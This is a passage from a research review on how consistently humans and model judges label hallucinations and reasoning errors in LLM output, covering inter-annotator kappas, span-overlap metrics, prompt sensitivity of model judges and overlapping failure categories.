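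Pagnoni and colleagues then took the sentences that all three annotators had called not factual, which should have been the easier ones to classify, and measured agreement on the type of error. With eight options (the seven categories and "other"), kappa was 0.39. Some of the disagreement may come from sentences with several errors, where two annotators could each correctly name a different one. But anyone who uses FRANK to report the share of Entity errors is relying on these judgements of type.

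The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, "near perfect" agreement with an expert at a kappa of 0.86. That figure compares one expert with the majority vote of the three crowd workers on whether a sentence is factual, for 201 datapoints from 20 summaries. Voting cancels out individual errors. In Bland's example, two labellers who are each right 90 percent of the time reach a kappa of 0.64 when half the items belong to the category. If three such labellers err independently, their majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time and reaches a kappa of 0.94 with an infallible expert, although no individual is more accurate than before. The 0.86 therefore supports using majority votes to decide whether a sentence is factual, but it doesn't show how consistently people apply the categories.

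How the annotators disagreed is more informative than either kappa. When two annotators chose Coreference and the third disagreed, the third said "not an error" 69.7 percent of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues explain that someone who has just read the article knows who "they" refers to and doesn't notice that the summary never says. They attribute this to the annotators rather than the scheme, which seems right, since anyone can check for a missing antecedent by rereading. Annotators also confused Relation errors with Out of Article errors, where rereading would help less. If a summary gives the wrong verb, one person may see a contradiction and another a relation that the article gives no way to verify, and the definitions don't settle which it is.

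### Where an error begins and ends

Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset of hallucinations, keeps each annotator's marks instead of merging them into one answer. Belikova and Rykov analysed its English test set, which has 154 model outputs and about eleven annotators for each. They compared annotators in pairs, leaving out pairs with identical marks and pairs in which someone had marked nothing. Of the remaining 6,280 pairs, all of which disagreed, 1,403 (22.3 percent) were nested, meaning that one person's marks lay entirely within the other's and both had marked the same number of separate stretches of text.

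In a nested pair, both annotators mark the same place and differ only in how much text they count as wrong. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the metric. Most of the metrics are versions of F1, which combines two proportions (how much of each annotator's marked text the other also marked) into a score between 0 and 1. The table shows scores for an invented pair, in which one annotator marks "2021" and the other, whose marks serve as the reference, marks "approved in 2021". The last column gives averages for 376 nested cases in Mu-SHROOM, with one annotator's marks compared to everything the others marked.

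| Metric | What counts as a match | Invented pair | Mu-SHROOM nested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0 | 0.032 |
| Character overlap divided by union | Shared characters as a share of all marked characters | 0.25 | 0.503 |
| Character F1 | Shared characters | 0.40 | 0.605 |
| Span Coverage F1 | A mark that lies inside the reference | 1 | 1.000 |

Belikova and Rykov proposed the last metric themselves, for cases where a narrower mark is a legitimate refinement of a wider one. In their test, marking a single character inside each reference span covered only 3.1 percent of the reference text on average but still got a perfect score. The score also depends on whose marks serve as the reference, so if the annotators in the invented example swapped roles, it would drop from 1 to 0.

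Measured agreement on location also depends on the reference used, so a figure for it means very little unless both the metric and the reference are given. When Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator with the text that a majority of the others had marked, exact span F1 averaged 0.288. When they used everything that any of the others had marked, exact span F1 fell to 0.071, while Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750.

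Annotators can also disagree about an error's type because they disagree about how much of the text is wrong. In FAVA, a single substitution repairs an Entity error but not a Sentence error. An annotator who marks only "2021" is likely to see an Entity error, while one who marks the whole clause has a better case for a Sentence error.

### Agreement for each category on natural errors

A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can hide categories that nobody applies consistently. Some of the best evidence on this comes from machine translation, because researchers in that field have long asked professionals to mark and classify errors in real output. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares three independent rounds of human annotation of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. Two annotators counted as agreeing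 on a category only if they marked overlapping text and gave it the same label. The table shows some of the categories, from most to least common.

| Category | F1 between human annotators |
|---|---|
| Any error, whatever its type | 0.51 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Awkward | 0.19 |
| Grammar | 0.18 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 |
| Omission | 0.36 |
| Spelling | 0.14 |
| Addition | 0.26 |
| Register (wrong level of formality) | 0.00 |

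F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so these figures are not comparable with kappas, but they show how much scores can vary between categories within one scheme. Rare categories tend to score lower, but rarity does not fully explain the differences, since Omission is less common than Awkward and scores almost twice as high. An annotator can check for an omission by comparing the translation with the source, whereas awkwardness is partly a matter of taste.

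Spelling doesn't fit that account, since it has a firm standard and still scores 0.14. This is probably because annotators overlook errors, and an error that only one person notices lowers the category's agreement score just as a dispute over its type would. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators marked 0.5 error spans per segment unaided and 1.6 with help from an AI system. If unaided annotators miss that many errors, low agreement on a category may be due more to the difficulty of finding its errors than to a vague definition.

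The severity labels show a similar spread, with an F1 of 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Annotators rarely agreed even on which segments had no errors (0.10), since segments often ran to several paragraphs and a single disputed error was enough to prevent agreement.

### What the high figures measure

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 report much better agreement. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.83 across two tasks in English. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.94 to 0.98 for answers in Arabic, and *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), also in Arabic, reports 0.80 even with 22 types. In *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used 11 categories, annotators agreed on 80.56 percent of items. The annotators' tasks differed considerably across these studies.

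| Study | What people judged | Options | Origin of errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Type of an agreed error | 8 | Natural | Kappa 0.39 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Type of a change between two texts | 4 | Planted | Kappa 0.74 to 0.83, by language |
| Alansari and colleagues | Whether an answer is a hallucination | 2 | Natural | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98, by model |
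| Bekhouche and colleagues | Type, reviewing an expert's label | 5 or 22 | Natural | Kappa 0.86 or 0.80 |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether an item fits its preset type | 2 | Planted | 80.56 percent, uncorrected |

A language model created the Halluverse-M3 items by editing correct answers or summaries, with instructions to insert one error of a stated type: entity, relation or sentence. Annotators saw the original beside the edited version and chose one of the three types, or a null label if the edit was ungrammatical or introduced no hallucination. They could locate the change by comparing the two texts, and the design allowed only one error per item, so they never had to search for an error or choose between two in one sentence. Even so, kappa was 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), an earlier dataset built in much the same way, annotators had a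 45-minute training session and kappas were between 0.72 and 0.81.

These figures show that people can recognise clear examples made to fit the definitions, but not that natural errors fall into the same three groups or that the boundaries are in the right place. Under the formal definitions of Abdaljalil and colleagues, a date is an attribute of a statement, so changing 2019 to 2021 creates a relation error. The same change is a Circumstance error in FRANK and an Entity error in FAVA. Annotators could learn any one of these rules and apply it reliably.

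Inserting an error of a chosen type is difficult. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a definition and three examples of each error type, had it insert errors into correct outputs, and then used the same model to filter out failures. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,240 of the remaining items against the type definitions and some further criteria. Only 66.37 percent passed, even though GPT-4o had been told which type of error to insert. The categories may be hard to tell apart, GPT-4o may have followed the instructions poorly, or the extra criteria may have been strict.

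The 80.56 percent agreement also overstates consistency, because two annotators who pass most items will often agree by chance. If 66.37 percent is the share of items that both annotators passed, and their disagreements split evenly, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.47. If 66.37 percent is each annotator's own pass rate, kappa is about 0.56. Xu and colleagues repaired failed items where they could and kept only items on which both annotators agreed. This is sensible for building a test for detectors, but it removes the cases that would show where the categories fail.

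### High agreement under opposite rules

The 0.94 to 0.98 agreement on *HalluScore* (2026) was measured on natural errors. Two annotators compared seventeen models' answers to 827 questions with verified answers and supporting evidence. They chose only between hallucination and no hallucination, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on error types. They also followed firm rules for awkward cases. A wrong answer that expressed uncertainty counted as an ordinary error. An otherwise acceptable answer with a partial inaccuracy counted as "no hallucination", and the annotator recorded the false part separately.

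Bekhouche and colleagues used the opposite rule, under which one false detail makes the whole answer a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model was asked which chapter of the Quran has two places for prostration. It named the right chapter but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77, and the annotators labelled the answer a hallucination. Under the other dataset's rule, it could pass as a non-hallucination with a recorded inaccuracy. Kappa on the yes-or-no label is above 0.9 in both datasets. People therefore apply the boundary between a hallucination and a mostly correct answer reliably wherever the instructions put it, which makes the boundary an annotator convention. Alansari and colleagues combined the two datasets for part of their competition, so a detector may have to learn from similar answers with opposite labels.

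Annotators can agree well when the criterion is clear, even if it does not settle every awkward case in advance. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label 300 answers from three models, with a kappa of 0.808. The annotators looked for factual errors anywhere in the answer and could consult outside sources. Some labels would have changed if they had used the stricter criterion of faithfulness to the reference answer, which counts true additions as hallucinations, as RAGTruth does with the restaurant's credit cards. Valjakka and colleagues found that many automatic labelling methods penalise such additions even when researchers want to measure correctness.

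Agreement was lower on conversations with real users, whose requests seldom come with a verified answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.591 on whether a response contained any hallucination, which is close to FRANK's 0.58 despite the newer models and different task.

The best evidence that people can sort natural errors into fine types is the agreement of 0.80 that Bekhouche and colleagues report for 22 types. However, one expert in each subject labelled the answers, and two research assistants then reviewed the experts' records. This is an easier test than having two people start from unmarked text, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label and has no strong objection will tend to leave it, which counts as agreement. The same applies to the location of errors, where expert and reviewer reached a character F1 of 0.88, helped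 by a rule that marks should be "minimal but complete".

Reviewing doesn't guarantee agreement, though. *HalluScope* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, had three annotators check the marked spans and types in 100 items. They approved similar numbers of items but agreed little about which ones were wrong. Two judged the labels correct in 80 percent of items and the third in 76 percent. At those rates, any two would agree on 66 to 68 percent of items by chance. Actual pairwise agreement was 76, 74 and 66 percent, so the three kappas are only about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01.

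### How researchers raise agreement

Training and testing annotators is the least controversial method. Pagnoni and colleagues gave new workers a tutorial with feedback, then a qualifying test with a pass mark of 85 percent. During the real task they inserted sentences they had altered by negating a statement, swapping a pronoun, pasting in a sentence from another article or scrambling the words. They blocked anyone who caught fewer than half of these. Because the researchers knew the right answers, failure was a reasonable sign of inattention. Such checks improve the data without settling any borderline case, although they favour people who think of errors in the codebook's terms.

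Filtering annotators by how well they agree with one another is riskier. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two people labelled each item in the first round. If they disagreed, two more annotators labelled it in a second round, followed by another two if necessary. Before the second round, the researchers removed several annotators whom the Dawid–Skene statistical model had identified as low performers. This model estimates each person's reliability from everyone's labels, without an answer key. It can identify someone who clicks at random, but it may also give a low rating to someone who consistently applies a defensible minority reading. Removing such annotators will raise agreement whether or not it makes the labels more accurate.

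Adjudication, in which annotators discuss their disagreements or a senior colleague decides, can greatly increase agreement. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had experts and graduate students label hallucinations in summaries, first alone and then together. Agreement in the first round was in some cases as low as 0, and it rose sharply after discussion. Part of the rise was real improvement, because even experienced annotators had missed errors that a colleague could point out. Bao and colleagues also told annotators to keep their labels if they were confident, to limit the pressure to conform. Still, agreement after discussion shows only that these people could reach a common view by talking. First-round agreement is better evidence of whether others could get the same labels from the written definitions, so it matters that Bekhouche and colleagues calculated their kappas before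 adjudication.

Researchers can also rewrite the codebook. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, describe a summary that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The source says he first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. Annotators who know that Masters champions receive a green jacket will call the claim supported, and others may not. Ding and colleagues added a category, Out-Dependent, for claims that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. They assigned it to about 9 percent of the 2,044 sentences they labelled.

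This revision sharpens the concept. The old label combined two questions, whether the document implies the claim and whether the claim is true, and annotators answered differently because they knew different things about golf. Under the new scheme, they can reach the same label despite that difference. Some vagueness remains, because Ding and colleagues don't count knowledge of the language as outside knowledge, and one could argue that "green jacket" is an idiom for the Masters title. But there is less to dispute, and the reason for the dispute is clear. By contrast, the rule that a partial inaccuracy is "no hallucination" only settles which label annotators should choose, without identifying any property they had overlooked.

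A fair test of a revised codebook would have people who took no part in the discussions apply it to natural errors that nobody used in writing it. If they agree as often as the original team did, the agreement comes from the written rules rather than from the team's memory of how it settled past disputes. High agreement could still reflect a clearly worded convention, since new annotators would also agree on which sentences have fewer than twenty words. To count as real distinctions, the revised categories would also have to predict something that the old ones did not, such as which errors a model corrects when it is given the missing evidence.

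### Disagreement as information

All these methods treat disagreement as a fault to remove. Bao and colleagues tried to record some of it instead. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", their labels include "benign", for additions that a reader would accept, and "questionable", for cases that people may judge differently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes, 0.679 when they grouped benign cases with consistent ones, and 0.58 when they added questionable as a third option. By the usual standard, the taxonomy got worse with each step. Bao and colleagues see the drop as evidence that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels.

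Recording borderline cases separately shows how much they affect model rankings. Among the ten models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourch when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with a rate of 49 percent. When questionable and benign ones counted too, its rate was 84 percent and it tied for seventh. The researchers had selected difficult summaries, so these rates are not typical. But if each summary had only a yes-or-no label, readers would see one ranking and couldn't tell how much it depended on the borderline cases.

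Ding and colleagues object that the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently, and they found labelling errors connected with both. "Questionable" is a particular problem because each annotator has to predict whether other people would disagree. Researchers can measure that disagreement directly by collecting several independent labels and counting the split, as Mu-SHROOM's data allow. Ding and colleagues instead label a sentence Ambiguous when reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, and they keep each verdict. For example, one summary states that a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Fewer than 1 percent of their sentences were labelled Ambiguous, which suggests that ambiguous wording explains little of the disagreement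 in this field.

Low agreement does not prove that a category is inherently ambiguous. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents, draws that conclusion from low kappas between a model and human annotators (at most 0.211 for logical and referential errors), but a model that judges poorly would produce the same result. Having people relabel the same items after a few weeks would help separate these explanations. Annotators who contradict their own earlier labels are guessing or not paying attention. If they repeat their labels but still disagree with one another, they are reading the definition differently, and whoever wrote the codebook has to decide whether both readings deserve a category.

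## Overlapping categories and model judges in reasoning errors

Classifying a reasoning error requires following every step of a model's working. This is slow, so researchers often use a model judge. The labels then also depend on how the researchers word the judge's prompt and how they turn its findings into one label per error.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure a single type of reasoning error and found that these choices largely determined the result. In this error, which Beesetty named Compositional Collapse, a model identifies a necessary part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misapplies it. Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages, taken from a machine-translated public benchmark. The analysis covers 2,316 responses, but the problems have only eight distinct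 structures, repeated with different numbers and in different languages.

Claude Sonnet 5, a model made by Anthropic, judged each response. It read the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the final answer was right. It also checked for three types of failure, and for each type it either quoted a passage as evidence or wrote "none".

- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices or invents a required part of the problem, then drops it or misapplies it wholesale.
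- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that carries through the rest.
- **Format Instability:** the response breaks a required output format, which only one group of problems had.

Wrong answers with no evidence for any of these types went into a residual category, Mismodeling. Since the judge could quote evidence for several types in one response, a program checked the types in a fixed order and assigned the first with any evidence. Collapse came first in that order and was the most common failure in all twelve models.

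### The order of the tests

One problem is to find what percentage of 900 puppies have spots. Ibrahim owns 702 of them, all spotted, and 99 of the others are spotted too, so the correct answer is 801/900, or 89 percent. One response in Chinese included Ibrahim's puppies in the total but not among the spotted ones, which gives 99/900, or 11 percent. The judge recorded Collapse, presumably because the model had used the 702 puppies and then dropped them. But the response also fits the definition of Drift, since the total is right and a later step is wrong. If the judge quotes evidence for both, the program will assign whichever label it tests for first.

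Of 1,546 wrong answers, 775 (50.1 percent) had evidence for more than one error type, and 761 of those had evidence for exactly two, Collapse and Drift. The rest of the table can be approximated from Beesetty's percentages.

| Evidence the judge quoted | Failures | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | about 408 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Drift only | about 230 | Drift | Drift |
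| Collapse and Drift | 761 | Collapse | Drift |
| None | about 131 | Mismodeling | Mismodeling |

The remaining 16 or so involve Format Instability. Mismodeling can only come last, so there are six possible orders for the other three types. Across these orders, Collapse accounts for 26.4 to 76.4 percent of failures and Drift for 14.9 to 64.7 percent. Collapse is the largest category in three of the orders, and Drift is the largest in the other three. The 50-point range for Collapse is the share of failures with evidence for both Collapse and another type.

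Swapping the tests for Collapse and Drift changed the leading type in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge. Only 10.9 percent of its failures had evidence for more than one type, compared with 30.5 to 72.3 percent for the other models. Its errors may be easier to classify, or it may be more likely to find evidence for only one type when judging its own errors. The study's design can't distinguish these explanations.

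The order also changes which model appears more prone to Collapse, even though the verdicts are the same. When Collapse comes first, it accounts for 90.2 percent of failures in Neural-Chat-7b, the weakest model, and 62.5 percent in Claude Sonnet 5. When Drift comes first, Collapse still accounts for 51.6 percent of Sonnet 5's failures but at most 26.1 percent of Neural-Chat-7b's, because Drift accounts for the other 73.9 percent.

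Some of this overlap follows from the definitions. A model that notices a detail and later drops it has often got its early steps right and made a later error, so many cases of Collapse will also count as Drift. The two types therefore work poorly as alternatives to each other, but their overlap doesn't show that two separate processes went wrong in the same response. The extent of the overlap also depends on the judge's prompt, which was itself a problem.

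Other taxonomies also have to choose one label when several fit. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) always ranks gaps in disciplinary knowledge above misunderstandings, and misunderstandings above logical errors, so its count of logical errors leaves out any that occurred alongside a knowledge gap. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a model lists the causes of each wrong answer in order, and the first becomes the primary label. Experts reviewed all 19,595 labels, but where two labels fit, either would pass review. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has a model choose the "most critical mistake", a criterion at least based on the response, though the judge still has to decide what counts as critical.

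### Agreement on the answer and on the type

To check the judge, Beesetty had eleven native speakers, one for each language, read 179 of the responses. They first decided whether the final answer was correct. If it wasn't, they decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They did not see the category's name or the judge's verdict.

The judge and the humans agreed on whether answers were correct with a kappa of 0.932. They differed on only four responses, all of which involved text that had been cut short. The humans found 142 answers wrong, and they and the judge labelled Collapse on those answers as follows.

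| | Human: Collapse | Human: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the humans agreed on (38 + 34) / 142 = 0.507 of the items. The judge chose Collapse for 94 of the 142 items (0.662) and the humans for 52 (0.366), so by chance both would choose it on 0.662 × 0.366 = 0.242 of the items and both would reject it on 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.214. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.457, and kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093 before rounding. In FRANK, by comparison, kappa fell only from 0.58 for whether a sentence was wrong to 0.39 for the type of error.

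A rare category can produce a low kappa, as Bland's example showed, but Collapse was common on both sides. Raw agreement was also only five percentage points above chance. Two other agreement statistics, which are less sensitive to unequal category sizes, were 0.014 and 0.015.

Checking the judge against a second model would have been misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the judge's original prompt, reached a kappa of 0.348 with the judge but at most 0.090 with either of the two sets of human labels that Beesetty collected. A third model, Qwen2.5-32b, erred in the opposite direction and labeled only 13.2 percent of the wrong answers as Collapse.

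### A second reader and a second prompt

A kappa of 0.093 could mean that the category is vague or that the judge is unusual. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 responses. These second annotators marked 21 responses "Unclear". On the other 121, the two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659. Counting every "Unclear" as a yes lowers the kappa to 0.467, and counting every one as a no gives 0.650, so human agreement stays well above 0.093 even with the hard cases included.

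Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the 142 responses again, this time with the human instructions word for word.

| Pair | Responses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 121 | 0.659 |
| Original judge and first human | 121 | 0.074 |
| Original judge and second human | 121 | 0.094 |
| Re-prompted judge and first human | 106 | 0.537 |
| Re-prompted judge and second human | 106 | 0.636 |
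| Re-prompted judge and original judge | 106 | 0.197 |

The re-prompted judge also used "Unclear", which is why its rows cover fewer responses. On the same 106 responses, the original judge reached only 0.147 with the second human, so the re-prompted judge did not gain its advantage by skipping difficult ones. Changing the instructions removed most of the disagreement even though the model, the responses and the human labels stayed the same. The main fault was therefore in the original prompt rather than in the model or the category.

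Beesetty identifies four differences between the two sets of instructions. The original prompt included details that the model had "noticed or invented", whereas the human version covered only noticed ones. It told the judge to look for evidence of every failure type, which may encourage the judge to find some, while the humans answered a single yes-or-no question. It gave no worked example, and it told the judge to compare the response with the reference answer. The experiment changed all four together, so it can't show which mattered. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) studies similar choices in other tasks. According to Han and Kim's summary in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it found that examples and separate calls for each criterion tend to raise agreement with humans.

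The worked example also limits what the experiment can show about the category. Both groups of humans and the re-prompted judge saw the same clear-cut case, in which a model computes a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. They may have agreed because they were all looking for responses like that one. If so, the 0.659 reflects how easy the example is to recognise, and a different example could have changed which responses counted as members of the category. Repeating the experiment with a new example, or with none, would test this.

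The original judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since its wider definition may have described a different category with the same name. The humans answered only the question about Collapse, so their agreement shows that people can reproduce that category, but not that they can separate it from Drift. Nobody knows whether the 50.1 percent overlap would remain under the narrower instructions.

### How much wording alone matters

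Beesetty's two prompts differed in content. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the wording, for example from "Is the response understandable?" to a question about whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models judged the same material under five wordings of each prompt. Repeated runs with the same wording agreed at a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89, but agreement across wordings averaged 0.40. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some of the changes in the models' judgments may be legitimate, because people rated the equivalence of the wordings at 76 out of 100.

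In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges. They compared each judge's verdicts under two wordings, then subtracted the disagreement that appeared when the judge saw the same wording twice. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. More than half of the coherence effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the scale to two values. The effect sizes aren't comparable with those of Subasic and colleagues, who measured chance-corrected agreement across five wordings rather than raw agreement between two.

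Subasic and colleagues found that judgements with a concrete standard, such as whether an answer was correct, were on average more stable than those with looser standards. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no such consistent pattern, since rewording caused a 4.5-point drop when judges chose the better of two responses, slightly less than for factual correctness. Neither study tested error types, but deciding whether a model noticed something and then abandoned it takes a lot of interpretation, so rewording could well affect that judgement. This concern applies to any taxonomy that depends on one model annotator with one prompt, including MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent AI systems.

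Getting the judges to agree more with one another won't necessarily make them agree more with human experts. Han and Kim found the parts of a scoring guide on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them. On a dataset of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement Han and Kim had set in advance.

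### Faulty translations that looked like faulty reasoning

The judge also disagreed with the humans mainly by finding Collapse more often. It found Collapse in 66.2 percent of the wrong answers, while the first group of humans found it in 36.6 percent, a ratio of 1.81. Beesetty checked which problems produced this gap instead of attributing it to a bias of model judges, and found that the ratio was 4.18 on two puppy problems and 1.17 on everything else.

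Two of the nine translations of these problems, the Bengali and the Chinese, don't say that Ibrahim's puppies have spots. The Chinese text gives no reason to count his 702 puppies as spotted, so it supports an answer of 11 percent. The response that seemed to fit both Collapse and Drift was therefore an example of neither. All twelve models scored zero on the puppy problems in Bengali and Chinese because the reference answer was still 89 percent.

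The judge, told to compare responses with the reference answer, recorded Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses in the sample. The two groups of humans recorded it in 4 and 8. A reviewer of one Chinese response volunteered that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned".

Comparing the numbers in different translations of a problem can catch some defects automatically. Beesetty used this check to find a Chinese version of a problem that replaced "eight vacant apartments" in each of five complexes with "every apartment", which changes the number of vacant units from 40 to 500. The check missed the defect in the puppy problem because the faulty translations contain all the right numbers and omit only the spots.

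The defects don't explain the low agreement, though, because kappa between the judge and the humans was still only 0.180 without the puppy problems. On the puppy problems in the other languages, the judge found Collapse in 76 percent of the wrong answers and the humans in 28 percent. But most of those responses were in Telugu, and the first-round reviewer for Telugu was Beesetty, so this remaining gap is weak evidence.

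A taxonomy can include a class for such cases. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models via Reasoning Process Error Classification*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually sorted 583 apparently wrong answers to mathematics problems into 21 classes. One class, with 15 cases, covers faulty reference answers and responses that were correct after all. A judge without that option would have to label these cases as model errors. The class totals sum to 634, so at most 51 of the 583 problems (9 percent) had more than one label. Beesetty's study found far more overlap, at 50.1 percent. The difference suggests that overlap depends heavily on the definitions and on how hard the labeller looks for each type.

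### A taxonomy on which humans agree

Beesetty's single-author study uses one self-made taxonomy and eight school-level problem structures. Each language had one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer would have the same effect on the results as a language with unusual errors. These results give reasons to check other taxonomies but don't show that those taxonomies have the same faults.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) examines whether quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory, changes how models reason. Its taxonomy has two categories for correct answers and four for wrong ones. In Shortcut Collapse, a model skips required steps, and in Confidence Snowballing, one early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning. Two people labelled 300 responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.906. All 21 of their disagreements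 were about whether a correct answer showed enough working to count as "No Failure", which is a matter of degree.

The same two people agreed perfectly on Confidence Snowballing. When two model judges labelled a separate sample of 600 responses, they agreed on 71.3 percent overall but on none of the 36 in that category. As in Beesetty's study, people could label a category consistently when model judges could not. But the category was rare, so the perfect human agreement may be based on only a few responses.

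The main results rely on one of these judges, Llama-3.3-70B, which labelled 30,000 responses. After the most aggressive quantization, Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8 to 0.2 percent of wrong answers in the smallest model, and Shortcut Collapse rose from 44 to 78 percent. Oladri and colleagues call the fall only suggestive and consider the rise more reliable, because the judges agreed on 80.6 percent of Shortcut Collapse cases. But each wrong answer gets exactly one label, so the two changes aren't independent. If the judge started labelling snowballing errors as shortcuts, that could explain up to 15.6 points of the 34-point rise.

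Some of the paper's examples also look wrong as printed. Shortcut Collapse is a category reserved for wrong answers, but in its example the problem is to find how far a car travels in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour, and the model correctly answers 150 miles. By the paper's definitions, a correct answer with a missing step belongs in Hollow Convergence instead.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to report how often categories occur together. Beesetty needed no new labels for this because the judge had already recorded evidence for each type separately. Changing the order of the tests takes only one more pass over the saved verdicts. If the leading category changes, a researcher can report the share of failures with any evidence for each type, which doesn't depend on the order. For Collapse, that share ranged from 50.0 to 90.2 percent across the twelve models. These shares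 still depend on the judge's prompt, and they no longer add up to 100 percent across types.

Allowing several labels from the start also removes a source of false disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare "forced choice", in which a rater picks one option, with "response sets", in which a rater picks every reasonable option. Under forced choice, two raters who both see Collapse and Drift in a response can appear to disagree if they pick different labels. In the later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks, judges selected by checking them against forced choices performed as much as 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets.

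An annotator who assigns several labels may also have described one mistake twice. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of research decisions, therefore allows up to two secondary labels, but only for distinct errors, not for the cause and consequence of the same error. The primary label goes to the error that could be corrected with the smallest change to the original decision. This rule is better motivated than a fixed order, but labelling takes longer because the annotator has to work out what would have corrected the decision.

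Another approach is to rewrite the definitions so that the categories can't overlap. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, studied questions that require a model to combine several documents. They began with loose labels such as "overthinking" and rewrote the taxonomy twice because annotators couldn't keep the categories apart. Most of the final categories depend on whether the model consulted too few documents, the right number or too many, so a response can't belong to two of those groups. Some overlap remains because "question misinterpretation" doesn't depend on a count, and a model that misreads the question may also consult too many documents. Agreement between a model judge and humans on the final categories ranged from 46.6 to 92.6 percent, depending on the dataset and the model under test.

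Researchers can guard against an unlucky prompt by running the judge with several wordings and combining the results. Subasic and colleagues report that using all five wordings costs five times as much as using one, while a selective method achieves 86 percent of the full gain in robustness for about twice the cost of a single wording. Model calls are cheap enough to make this practical for many projects. Han and Kim, for example, paid about $237 for 129,770 calls.

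Adding a second human annotator takes the most time, but in Beesetty's study nothing else could have shown that the category was usable. Yadav and colleagues report that their harder responses took about four minutes each to annotate, so 142 responses would take about nine and a half hours at that rate. The sample also has to include the cases on which models do badly. When results were in for only six languages, the judge and the humans found Collapse at similar rates, 62.1 and 58.6 percent, and the large gap between them appeared only later. Those six were the languages in which the models performed best.

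## Whether failure categories for AI agents carry over to new systems

A taxonomy that works well on the systems its designers studied may fail on others, just as the trouble with Beesetty's judge appeared only in the later languages. AI agents are a hard test because their designs vary widely. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running code or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again. In a multi-agent system, several agents take different roles and exchange messages. A category that marks a real distinction should be recognisable in any system where that failure can happen, but one that depends on its designers' instructions may need rewriting.

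### The fourteen modes of MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read roughly 150 traces, records of what the agents wrote and did during a run, and arrived at fourteen failure modes in three groups. Several later studies start from MAST.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | 1.1 disobeying the task specification; 1.2 disobeying the role specification; 1.3 step repetition; 1.4 loss of conversation history; 1.5 being unaware of termination conditions |
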